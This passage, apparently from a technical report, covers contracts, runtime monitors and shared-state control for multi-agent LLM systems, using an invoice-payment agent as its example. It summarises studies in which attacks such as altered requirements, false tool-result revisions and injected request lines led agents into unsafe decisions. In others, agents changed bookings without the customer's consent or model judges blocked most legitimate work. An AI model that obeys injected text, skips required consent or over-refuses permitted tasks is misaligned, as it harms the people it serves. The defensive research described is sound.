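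| A check applies on the main path but not on others | 101 | 28 |
| The request mixes in outside text unmarked, or alters the input | 93 | 27 |
| The model has more tools or powers than it needs | 90 | 27 |
| The prompt asks for something that code should check | 43 | 12 |

STORM, a research system, has a topic check that is too weak. It asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". A lower-case "no" therefore counts as approval, and so does a refusal to answer.

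About 82 percent of the calls had code checks both before and after, yet only 5.3 percent met every expected constraint. The 5.3 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a task typically had four constraints and 37 percent of constraints were met overall. If constraints were met independently at that rate, only about 2 percent of tasks would meet all four. The 63 percent of constraints that went unmet is a more informative figure, but it depends on a reconstruction of what developers should have wanted, and the reviewers were among the paper's authors.

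Most gaps weren't security holes: Weng and colleagues found no working route to harm in 83 percent of them. They traced 114 gaps to 60 specific weaknesses and triggered 38 of these in tests. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed every known variant in 23. Their screening excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a poor result, but those can still matter, for example when a firm pays the wrong invoice.

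### What MCP and A2A settle

Two open protocols standardise much of the interface, so builders don't have to invent all of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every tool to have an input schema but makes the output schema optional. If a tool has an output schema, the server that runs the tool must return results that fit it. The client that receives the results should check that they fit, but doesn't have to. The protocol also distinguishes malformed requests from errors a model could fix, such as a departure date in the past, and recommends passing the fixable errors back to the model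 so that it can try again.

This version also dropped sessions, which had let a server keep information from earlier calls on the same connection. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to keep information between calls now returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. With a shopping basket, for example, later messages include the basket's identifier, which shows that they depend on an earlier call. The builder still has to decide how long the basket lasts and make the server check, on every call, that the caller is allowed to use it.

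A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and a connector that MuleSoft released on 2 November still targets that version (*A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four basic objects: a card that advertises an agent, a task, the messages about it and the artifacts it produces. A task is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as working, waiting for input, completed, failed or rejected, and a client that tries to cancel a finished task gets a specific error. The client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, which is consistent with Parnas's principle of information hiding.

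The A2A protocol does not define what an agent's work means. An agent's card lists its skills, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept". The card gives a skill's inputs and outputs as media types, which can indicate structured data but not that the data must include an amount in cents with tax. The status "completed" also doesn't show whether the bank has executed a payment order or only received it.

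Builders also have to supply some information about authority and evidence. A team at Eon, a cloud data company, reports in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough information about sources for someone else to check the answer. The team would still choose A2A over writing its own message format for each agent. Ye and Tan point out that neither protocol limits what an agent may spend.

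### A contract for the payment agent

The contract below covers a single decision, whether to pay one invoice. The field names could go into either protocol.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Version and owner | 1.0.0. The head of accounts approves the rules. A named engineer maintains the tests. |
| Input fields | `request_id`, `invoice_id`, `supplier_id` (text); `amount_cents` (whole number above 0, tax included); `currency` ("EUR"); `pay_by` (date); `approval_id` (text, may be empty); `conditions` (list of exact quotations, may be empty) |
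| Preconditions | R1. The orchestrator sends the request on behalf of someone who may order this payment. R2. Above 10,000 euros, `approval_id` points to a manager's approval of this invoice and amount. |
| Required evidence | R3. The invoice, and the firm's own record of the supplier's account. R4. A complete payment history, read in the last five minutes, with no earlier payment or open order for this invoice. R5. For every condition, a record showing that it has been met. |
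| Acceptable outcomes | R6. "paid": the bank confirms that it has executed one transfer of the full amount to the recorded account. R7. "not paid": no order reached the bank, or the bank rejected it, and the reply gives the reason. R8. "unconfirmed": the agent sent an order and doesn't know what the bank did with it. |
| Output fields | `request_id`, `invoice_id`, `bank_reference`, `reason` (text); `status` (one of the three above); `amount_cents` (whole number); `evidence` (list of record numbers) |
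| Prohibitions | R9. Don't take an account number from anywhere but the firm's supplier records, or include one in the output. R10. Don't send a second order for the same invoice. R11. Don't contact the supplier or the manager. R12. Don't skip a check to meet `pay_by`. |
| Budget | 20 tool calls, 60,000 tokens, 30 minutes and one payment order |
| On failure | R13. If evidence is missing or documents disagree, don't pay. Name the problem and ask the orchestrator. R14. If the result is "unconfirmed", stop. The orchestrator refers it to the accounts department. |

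The earlier instruction mistakenly allowed the payment agent to report only "paid" or "not paid". If the bank's reply never arrives, the agent has to guess, and "not paid" could lead the orchestrator to send the request again. The "unconfirmed" option distinguishes missing evidence from a verified negative in the output as well as the input.

Suppose the orchestrator sends a correct request for invoice 2291, with the manager's words in the `conditions` field: "hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery". The payment agent replies:

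```json
{
  "request_id": "pay-2291-01",
  "invoice_id": "2291",
  "status": "paid",
  "amount_cents": 1240000,
  "bank_reference": "TR-48817",
  "evidence": ["INV-2291", "SUP-310", "HIST-0912", "APP-77", "WH-5518"],
  "reason": ""
}
```

The message fits the schema, with every field present and of the right type. Its contents are also true, since the amount is correct, the transfer took place and all five records exist. But WH-5518 is a warehouse note confirming that a delivery is booked for Thursday. The agent mistook this for proof of delivery and paid for paper that hasn't arrived, which breaks R5 and goes against the manager's request.

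The owner can close this gap by requiring a goods-received record with the invoice's order number, which ordinary code can recognise. Other faults are harder to catch by adding fields. Most invoices have no conditions, so a request with an empty `conditions` field is valid, and if the orchestrator has left a condition out, only a comparison with the manager's original message would reveal it. If the agent reports "paid" when the bank has merely accepted the order, the message is false but looks the same as a true one. MCP's example of an output schema declares a temperature as a number and puts "Temperature in celsius" in the description, which a schema check doesn't test, so a server that returned 72, meaning Fahrenheit, would pass.

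### Rigidity and upkeep

Contracts take time to write, and Song finds that the scarcest resource is usually the time of people who know the business, not programmers. Handing the drafting to a model is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, includes a benchmark in which models translating plain language into a formal planning language preserved the meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the time. The survey rates most of its main evidence as very uncertain, and a table of plain rules is easier to write than a formal language. Such a table is also easier to review, which is a good reason to prefer it.

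Interfaces change. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns that the move to A2A 1.0 broke compatibility with older clients, and Ghumare found that nearly everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, had become wrong in its details. An agent can advertise the old and new versions side by side, but both must then be maintained. MCP's latest revision added a formal policy for retiring features, according to the Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026).

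In response to the complaint about upkeep, Song argues that providers retire models, managers revise policies and other departments rename columns whether or not the firm has a contract. With a contract, the firm can rerun the same tests after each change instead of discovering the effect when a payment goes wrong. This is plausible, but nobody has compared the cost of the tests with the cost of the failures they prevent.

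Rigidity is the more serious problem. A fixed list of fields works only if someone can predict what the receiver will need, which Hearsay-II's designers couldn't do. A free-text field for unexpected facts helps, provided the receiver treats its contents as unverified. An agent could also put an account number there, so the field needs the same prohibitions as the rest of the message. For open-ended research, where the orchestrator reads and weighs the findings, a good instruction is probably enough. Song recommends contracts for work where a wrong action has serious consequences, and doubts that they suit creative writing or companionship.

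Even there, Song advises starting with one contract for one important decision, testing it on roughly 8 to 20 situations, and building more only after it has caught a real problem. If a fixed program can satisfy the contract, the firm doesn't need an agent for that job. The payment contract comes close to this, because nearly all of it consists of lookups and comparisons that ordinary code could do. The main task left for a language model is deciding whether a warehouse record meets a condition that a manager wrote in plain words.

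## Enforcing a contract while the agents run

If a contract exists only in a prompt, nothing forces the agent to follow it. The payment agent may read the rule that every condition needs a record to prove it, and still pay without one. Often no one would notice. In the 40 open-source systems that Weng and colleagues studied, 48 percent of model outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and 73 percent of those never reached a person.

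Software can enforce a contract by checking each message, offering an agent only the tools it may use at that moment, fixing the order in which agents communicate, or comparing the final decision with the original requirements.

| Mechanism | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking messages | The receiver never acts on a message that fails the check | A message can pass the check and be false |
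| Offering only permitted tools | The agent can't take an action that the current stage of the work rules out | The software may be wrong about the stage, or the agent may misuse a permitted tool |
| Fixing the order of communication | Messages arrive in the planned order, and no agent waits for a message that will never come | The plan or the contents of the messages may be wrong |
| Checking the final decision | The system never carries out a decision that breaks a recorded requirement | The record may omit a requirement or misstate it |

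The payment agent's mistake with record WH-5518, when it paid for paper that was only booked for delivery, is a useful test case.

### Checking each message

The simplest mechanism is code that rejects a message if it finds something wrong. Developers use such checks more for format than for meaning. Weng and colleagues found that the programs they studied left 13 percent of format constraints to the prompt alone, compared with 28 percent of constraints on meaning.

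A check can also test the wrong thing. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs part of a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contains a code block with a particular label. It checks that there is code to run, but not whether anyone approved running it.

Giving agents structured data helps little if nothing checks its contents. In an experiment described below, Chen and colleagues had agents pass on requirements as either free text or structured data, with no check on the outcome. The small model Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 62.5 percent of runs with free text and 56.2 percent with structured data.

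The message that cited WH-5518 had the right fields and types, so a schema check would accept it. Code that looked up the record and required a goods-received entry would reject it, but that check has to run before the tool call that sends the order, because the money has gone by the time the payment agent reports back.

### Offering only the permitted tools

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that changes an agent's list of tools as its work proceeds. The developer writes the agent's job as a finite-state protocol, which is a fixed set of stages, called states, and the actions available in each. Formally, a protocol is

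P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The last part, δ(s, a), is the set of states that action a can lead to from state s. If δ(s, a) has no value, the action isn't available in that state.

Sikaroudi's example is an agent that gives refunds. It first verifies the customer's identity and moves to the state "verified", or to the final state "denied" if the check fails. From "verified" it can only propose a refund, which moves it to "awaiting approval". The model can then ask for approval, but only a person can give it, and that person's answer moves the agent to "refunded" or "denied".

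Concordat rejects a badly formed protocol before any agent runs. A protocol must meet five conditions:

1. It has at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no further actions.
3. Every available action leads to at least one state.
4. The agent can reach every state from the start.
5. From every state, the agent can reach a final one.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends. It ensures that a way to finish exists, but the model may still fail to take it.

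On every turn, the software sends the model only the tools that the current state allows. If the model calls another tool, the software returns an error message and doesn't run the tool. A protocol for the payment agent could look like this.

| State | Tools on offer | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Received | `look_up_record` | Received |
| Received | `run_checks` | Checked, or not paid if a check fails |
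| Checked | `send_order` | Paid, not paid or unconfirmed, depending on the bank's reply |
| Paid, not paid, unconfirmed | None | These are final states |

The agent can't send a second order in the same run, because the tool disappears after the first. A new run would start at "received", so the firm still needs to check its payment history. WH-5518 would no longer cause an early payment if `run_checks` were ordinary code that looked for a goods-received record. If `run_checks` used a language model to judge whether the record met the manager's condition, that model could make the same mistake as the payment agent and unlock the order.

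Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel flights. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. Sikaroudi's protocol had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". Tools that change bookings were available only in "confirmed", which the agent entered when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Any other message returned it to "chatting".

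To test the rule, Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to resist the first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking". They would say yes if the agent asked again. The standard agent, which had the same policy in its prompt but always had access to every tool, made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1. The restricted agent made no unconfirmed changes.

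The count of zero violations was guaranteed, because the test and the gate used the same definition of consent. The informative result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the standard agent's changes and found only two that arguably gave consent, both with the words "go ahead". Searching for "yes" is also a crude way to detect consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use.

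With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the rule in either version, so a test without pressure would have missed the problem. In the first pressure run with Haiku, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, but 8 of them still received full marks under the benchmark's own scoring because the bookings ended up as the customer wanted.

The restriction had no clear effect on task success. The restricted agent completed 105 of 128 runs with Haiku, against 112 for the standard agent, and 22 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1, against 20. In most of the Haiku runs that only the standard agent completed, the restricted agent gave up after repeated refusals and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to restate the change and ask again, and with gpt-4.1 the restricted agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one. The model changed at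 the same time as the instructions, so it isn't clear how much the instructions helped.

Concordat also protects a protocol when someone modifies the agent. Suppose a developer extends the refund agent with an `instant_refund` tool that leads straight to "refunded". The library checks every route through the new protocol against the old protocol and rejects the extension, because the original reaches "refunded" only after verification, a proposal and approval. Developers can therefore change an agent without accidentally removing its safeguards, which supports the component school's aim of replaceable parts.

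The experiment involved one agent and one customer. A system with several agents can fail even when each agent follows its own protocol, because one agent's next step may depend on a decision that another hasn't shared with it.

### Fixing the order of communication

Computer scientists have worked on this problem for conventional programs since the 1990s. A session type describes the messages in a conversation and their order, such as "send a number, receive yes or no, end". Multiparty session types start from one description of the whole conversation and derive each participant's part from it. A compiler can then check that each program follows its part. It can't check a language model this way, so the code around the model has to enforce the order.

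*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes ZipperGen, a system that enforces a contract while the agents run. A developer writes one global workflow that specifies which agent sends what to whom and which agent makes each decision. ZipperGen then splits the workflow into a local program for each agent, a step known as projection. A line in which agent A sends a message to agent B becomes "send" in A's program, "receive" in B's, and nothing in the other agents' programs. Ordinary code sends and receives the messages, and the models are called only for the work between them.

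Decisions are harder to project, as one of the paper's examples shows. A planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, a human reviewer sends a critique to the orchestrator, which in this example only combines results. Either way, an executor carries out the plan and sends its result to the orchestrator.

Suppose each agent handles whichever message arrives first. The planner sends its plan to both the reviewer and the executor, and the executor's result reaches the orchestrator before the reviewer's critique. The workflow requires the orchestrator to take the critique first, so the run can no longer finish as planned. If the orchestrator instead always waited for a critique, then whenever the planner skipped the review, the run would deadlock, meaning it would be stuck waiting for a message that can't come.

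The orchestrator does not have the planner's decision on whether to request a review. ZipperGen therefore adds a control message in which the planner sends this decision to every other agent in either branch. The local programs then look like this.

| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide on a review. Send the decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If there is a review, send the plan to the reviewer. Send the plan to the executor. |
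| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If there is a review, read the plan and send a critique to the orchestrator. |
| Executor | Wait for the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If there is a review, wait for the critique. Then take the result and write the summary. |

If the result arrives early, it stays in the queue from the executor until the orchestrator is ready for it. Many multiparty session types would reject a workflow in which an agent has to act differently after a decision that no one has told it about. ZipperGen adds the missing messages, so it can project every workflow whose messages have matching types.

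Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs are free of deadlock, meaning that any partial run can continue to a complete one. The Lean proof assistant checked the proof. The proof covers workflows that finish, so it assumes that every loop ends. It doesn't cover model calls that never return, and the researchers leave timeouts for future work.

The proof also doesn't cover whether the workflow is sensible. In the example, the executor carries out the plan while the reviewer is still reading it, so the critique can affect the summary but not the action. If the plan were a payment in the invoice system, the money could be sent before the review was finished. The designer has to put the manager's approval and the warehouse's confirmation before the transfer in the global workflow. ZipperGen preserves the order the designer chooses but doesn't check whether it is right.

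Projection also cannot guarantee the content of model outputs. Bollig and colleagues showed this by asking six models to write workflows for a small arithmetic problem. In one version, the expression contained a division by zero, and the instructions defined the whole expression as 0 in that case. ZipperGen accepted 28 of the 60 workflows after up to eight attempts each. All 28 ran to the end, but 6 returned the wrong answer, −10, because they treated only the division as 0. ZipperGen accepted GPT-4.1's first attempt every time, yet 4 of its 10 workflows gave the wrong answer.

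If the warehouse sent a message that a delivery is booked for Thursday, such a system would pass it without an error. Another check would still have to compare the decision to pay with what the manager asked for.

### Checking the decision against the request

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues tested this comparison on small invented office tasks. In each task, the agents had to choose values for three settings under two requirements, such as "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0". An orchestrator read the request, two workers proposed values, and a fourth agent, the merger, made the decision. The merger received the requirements in a signed list.

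1. The orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and wrote a test for it that code could run.
2. Code removed any item whose quotation didn't appear in the request, then signed the list.
3. When the list arrived, code checked the signature, and the system refused to act if anyone had altered the list.
4. Code ran every test on the merger's decision. If a test failed, the merger had one chance to correct the decision. If the new decision also failed, the system refused to act.

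With Qwen3-8B, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe decision under attack fell from 69.4 percent with ordinary structured messages to 9.0 percent with signed lists. These figures average the three attacks in the second to fourth rows below. In each cell, the first number is for structured messages and the second is for signed lists.

| Unsafe decisions | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
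|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2%, 14.6% | 2.8%, 11.1% | 8.3%, 16.7% |
| A requirement altered in transit | 91.7%, 0% | 83.3%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| A tool result with a false "revision" of a requirement | 64.6%, 14.6% | 0%, 11.1% | 2.8%, 16.7% |
| A note telling the merger that a requirement is only advisory | 52.1%, 12.5% | | |
| A false line in the request, before signing | 79.2%, 37.5% | 72.2%, 63.9% | 97.2%, 97.2% |
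| *Correct decisions, no attack* | 43.8%, 43.8% | 97.2%, 63.9% | 91.7%, 77.8% |

The zeros in the second row follow from the design, because an altered list no longer matches its signature. They also reflect the system refusing to act, since Qwen3-8B's system refused in 97.9 percent of those runs and never completed the task correctly. A list without a signature gave little protection against this attack. The code applied the attacker's version of the requirement, and 79.2 percent of runs ended in an unsafe decision.

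The other two attacks in the 69.4 percent average barely affected Qwen3-8B, which made unsafe decisions more than half the time even without an attacker. Most of the improvement for those attacks therefore comes from catching the model's ordinary mistakes. The checks turned many wrong decisions into refusals but didn't increase the number of correct decisions.

The other two models made few ordinary mistakes, so the signed list caught few errors, and their results were worse with it when there was no attacker. Some orchestrators recorded a requirement wrongly, and the code then enforced the wrong version. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator also failed to produce a usable list in 8 of 36 tasks. For models like these, whether a signed list is worth using depends on how likely someone is to tamper with messages.

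### Why a signature can't correct the record

In the last attack in the table, Chen and colleagues added one line to the request before the code signed the list. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. Unsafe decisions with signed lists rose sharply in all three models, and every such decision came from a list that was already wrong when it was signed.

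The receiver's signature check shows whether the orchestrator's list of requirements is the same list that the signer signed. It can't show whether the list is faithful to the original request, because the check doesn't use the request. The later check of the decision also uses only the list, so neither check detects a decision that breaks a requirement missing from the list.

Suppose the orchestrator quotes the manager's instruction to "hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery" but writes a test that accepts any warehouse record for the order, whether or not it confirms delivery. Record WH-5518 passes the test. The quotation is genuine and the signature is valid, and they stay that way no matter how many agents pass the list along. To find the error, someone has to compare the test with the manager's words.

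Chen and colleagues added such a comparison before the signing step. Their code blocked signing if, for example, the request contained a word of obligation such as "must" in a sentence that no item covered, or if an item treated a preference as mandatory. When they applied these checks to the recorded runs, the checks caught every unsafe decision from the false lines. The check for uncovered obligations contributed each time.

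With Qwen3-8B, the checks also refused 45.8 percent of requests that contained no attack, compared with 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2 percent with gemma-4-12b. Of the 34 refused runs, only 5 would have succeeded, 4 of them with Qwen3-8B. Another 16 would have ended in an unsafe decision, and 13 would have failed or ended in a refusal anyway.

The benefit is probably overstated as well, because Chen and colleagues took some of the phrases their code looked for from the attacks and didn't test a reworded attack. The code would also miss a wrong number in the proposed test if the quotation with it was correct. For a large payment, it seems safer to show the manager the quotation and the proposed test side by side before signing. Chen and colleagues recommend that a person confirm actions that can't be undone, but they didn't test this.

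### Code or a model as the checker

A designer could replace the coded tests with a second language model that reads the requirements and judges the decision. Chen and colleagues compared the coded tests with a model judge on the same Qwen3-8B runs. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the tests caught 78.7 percent and the judge caught 59.0 percent. On a sample of 28 correct decisions, the tests' false alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the judge's. The tests missed violations because the list of requirements was wrong, and no unsafe decision got through when the list was perfect.

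The other two models made too few wrong decisions for a useful comparison, and Chen and colleagues didn't try a stronger checking model, which might have closed the gap. The overhead is easier to judge. The coded tests take microseconds, and a system that combined them with an unsigned list used 18 percent more tokens than structured messages alone, compared with about 51 percent more for a system that relied on a checking model.

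*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks sequences of tool calls. It turns each rule into a small state machine that reads the calls in order and blocks any call that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. One rule requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42, so the monitor would block a $50 refund even after approval.

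On customer-service tasks with written procedures, an agent without a guard completed 91 percent of the permitted tasks but refused only 32 percent of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90 and 98 percent. A second model judging each call also gave 98 percent refusal, but it blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only 24 percent of the permitted tasks. Putting the procedure in the agent's prompt gave 64 percent completion and 94 percent refusal. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker agent, the refusal rate fell from 94 to 45 percent with the prompt but stayed at 98 percent with ContrAgent.

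These results favour checking rules with code wherever someone can write them as tests, but many rules can't be written that way. ContrAgent checks only tool calls and their surrounding context, so it can miss harmful advice in a reply to a customer. The tasks in *Signed but Not Safe* had only three settings with a few whole-number values each, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requirements in real firms often can't be expressed in that form. For example, code can test whether a warehouse has confirmed delivery only if the warehouse keeps a distinct kind of record for goods received. A model is still useful for checking the remaining rules, preferably with a person to settle the cases it flags.

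### When a check fails

A block prevents one bad action, but the agent still has to do something next. Sikaroudi's restricted agent transferred customers it could have helped. In one part of Xiao and colleagues' test, the agent received an explanation of the block and permission to retry, but it did not try again.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan for the agent to follow before it starts, with branches for different results. A program then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times. During the run, a monitor checks each call before it takes effect. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see which steps of the plan remain.

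Planning ahead also helps with duties that come after an action, such as asking the bank for confirmation once an order has gone out. A monitor can't block an omission of this kind, since the agent might still take the missing step later. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session. SOTERIA checks beforehand that every successful path through the plan includes these duties, and checks again at the end.

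In tests of SOTERIA, He and colleagues counted no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. As with Concordat, the monitor and the count used the same rules, and the researchers corrected some of those rules while auditing the results, so the effect on completed work is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88 percent of airline tasks and 90.4 percent of retail tasks. The best alternative completed 70 percent and 53.5 percent, even counting runs that broke the rules. But on longer tasks with files and documents, SOTERIA completed only 18.6 percent, while an agent without a guard completed 30.2 percent, though more than half of the unguarded agent's completed runs broke a rule. SOTERIA also cost more than twice as much per airline task as the unguarded agent.

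Most systems won't have a verified plan, so the designer has to choose between repairing the fault, asking someone and stopping. A single repair is worth trying when the agent can correct the fault from what it already has and nothing irreversible has happened. In Chen and colleagues' runs with an unsigned list and no attacker, 31 of 48 first decisions broke a requirement. The one permitted repair turned at least 6 of these into correct decisions. Of the 48 runs, 23 ended in a correct decision, 17 in a refusal and 7 in an unsafe decision, and 1 failed for other reasons.

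Repeated repairs are riskier because each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. If each wrong answer independently had a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 40 percent of the time.

Asking a person is better when the agent lacks a fact or the authority to decide. The system has to save the question, since a manager may take days to answer. ZipperGen stores each request to a person as a task in a database, so the system can restart and continue from the same point without asking again.

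An agent should stop when its information about what has happened is no longer reliable. After SOTERIA blocks a tool call, the agent can try something else, because the tool hasn't run. If a tool runs and returns a result that breaks the tool's contract, SOTERIA ends the run, because its proofs relied on that contract. The stop also has to be binding. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects every action after the first violation, so the model that plans the robot's movements can't override it.

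In the invoice system, if a request gives the amount as text instead of a whole number, it goes back to the orchestrator for one correction. If the only warehouse record is a booking for Thursday, the payment agent reports that proof of delivery is missing, and the orchestrator asks the warehouse. If the bank's reply to a payment order never arrives, the software withdraws the payment tool for that invoice, and the accounts department checks with the bank whether the money has moved.

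## Managing memory and files that several agents use

Contracts and message checks cover what agents send each other, but agents also affect one another through shared records. The payment agent reads the firm's payment history before it pays and adds an entry afterwards. A strict ban on shared state would rule out this history, and two runs could then each pay invoice 2291.

Shared state is also hard to avoid when agents are building something too large to send in messages, such as a program of a million lines. Long projects need shared state too, because agents stop and start. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini gave every new agent an empty context, so the agents depended on progress files left by earlier ones. Some facts must also have a single current value, such as the money left in a budget. If agents pass that value in messages, each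 has its own copy, and the copies soon differ. The invoice reader doesn't have these problems because it needs only one document at a time.

| Form of shared state | What it holds | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | The messages and results of one run | Mistakes stay in it after someone has corrected them |
| Memory store | Facts, preferences and lessons that persist between runs | Entries go out of date, or were never true |
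| Task list | Tasks, who has claimed them and their status | Two agents claim one task, or an agent fails and leaves its claim behind |
| Code repository | The files of a program and the history of changes | Edits overwrite each other or don't work together |

Some current systems resemble Hearsay-II, which had a single blackboard. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a system whose agents for extraction, analysis, coding and validation communicate through a shared workspace. A language model reads the workspace and chooses the next agent.

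An O'Reilly article argues that memory, not messaging, determines whether a team of agents works. Without a shared record of past work, agents repeat what others have done and then have to reconcile different results. The article also promotes a database, MongoDB, so its case for shared memory should be read with some caution. But its advice to keep different kinds of memory for different lengths of time is sensible. Notes on the current step can be deleted when the task ends, a log of past tasks might be kept for months, and facts about suppliers should be kept until they change.

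### Stale reads, lost updates and conflicting edits

A stale read happens when an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. In a lost update, one agent's write erases another's. With conflicting edits, both agents' changes survive, but the combined result doesn't work.

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100 euros, and each needs to spend 60.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Balance on record |
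|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Spends 60, records 40 | | 40 |
| 4 | | Spends 60, records 40 | 40 |

The agents have spent 120 euros, overdrawing the budget by 20, but the record shows 40 left. Both agents did their arithmetic correctly, and a schema check would accept both writes. B acted on a stale read, and its write then overwrote A's.

A version check prevents this. The store gives the record a version number, say 7, and raises it by one with every write. Each agent has to state which version its write is based on. A's write is "set the balance to 40 if the version is still 7", so the store accepts it and moves to version 8. B's write also depends on version 7, so the store rejects it. B reads the record again and finds 40 euros, so it can't spend 60. The store has to compare the versions and make the change in one indivisible step, or both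 writes could pass the comparison before either took effect.

The version check protects only the record. If B has already spent its 60 euros by the time it tries to record them, the rejection comes too late. The agents should therefore reserve money first, spend it only if the store accepts the reservation, and release it if the purchase fails. An agent that crashes can leave money reserved, so reservations need a time limit. Payments with the status "unconfirmed" must be exempt from this limit, because that money may have left the account.

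A version check on one record also misses changes to other records. If the manager withdraws an approval after the payment agent has read it, the payment history is still at the version the agent expects, so the write goes through. To prevent this, the software would have to check the version of every record the decision depended on.

Language models add a further difficulty, because whatever an agent has read stays in its context after the original changes. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tested a similar situation by changing the relevant code while coding agents were working on a repair. The changes conflicted with the task, and the agent also received a message from a simulated user. Across nine models, the success rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Edits that didn't conflict with the task lowered it by only 0.1 points, according to Vaughan (2026), in an article also titled *SWE-Touch*,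 so agents coped well with file changes in themselves. In 63.3 percent of the 526 cases where the conflicting edit turned a success into a failure, the final program still contained the conflicting code. Some agents may have kept it because they thought the user wanted it, which would be less likely with an edit from another agent.

### Four ways to control writes

The most common remedies would handle the budget as follows.

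| Method | What happens to the two purchases | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | A locks the record, spends 60, records 40 and releases the lock. B waits, then reads 40. | Waiting, and locks that nobody releases |
| Single writer | A and B send requests to one program or agent, which grants A's and refuses B's. | Every change has to go through one place |
| Separate copies with a merge | Each agent records 40 in its own copy, and software combines the copies later. | Problems come to light late, or not at all |
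| Append-only log | Each agent adds the line "reserve 60". Code processes the lines in order, accepts A's and refuses B's. | The log grows, and code has to work out the current balance |

Merging is the worst choice for a budget. Git, the standard software for managing versions of a program, reports a conflict when two copies change the same line in different ways. Here both copies change 100 to 40, so git combines the identical edits without reporting a conflict. Merging suits a large program better, because most edits affect different places and tests can check the combined result.

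An append-only log keeps the information that the other methods overwrite. An entry like "reserve 60" records one agent's action, so two such entries can both be true, whereas "the balance is 40" depends on what every other agent has done. However, the full log is poor reading material for agents because it grows without limit and includes everything that later entries have replaced. The code editor company Cursor, whose experiments are described below, told its agents to rewrite their working notes frequently instead of appending to them. A firm can keep a permanent log for code and auditors and give agents a short, current summary.

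Without a policy for conflicting writes, the last write replaces the one before it. According to O'Reilly's article, this is almost never correct, because it corrupts the record and leaves no evidence. A person or a supervising agent needs to settle some conflicts, such as when two agents record different delivery dates and both cite a source.

### Large teams of coding agents

Cursor first gave its agents equal status and had them coordinate through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), reports that agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Locking caused delays even when it worked correctly, and twenty agents slowed to the output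 of two or three, spending most of their time waiting.

Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check, which was simpler and more robust. But the agents now avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. A version check can stop agents from erasing each other's work, but it doesn't make any agent responsible for the difficult tasks.

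The next designs gave agents different roles. In the final one, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, planners write no code. Each owns part of the project, creates tasks and can hand a narrower part to a subplanner. Workers carry out the tasks in their own copies of the repository and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends one handoff to the planner that requested the task, with its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. A week-long run on a web browser, which grew to more than a million lines, peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

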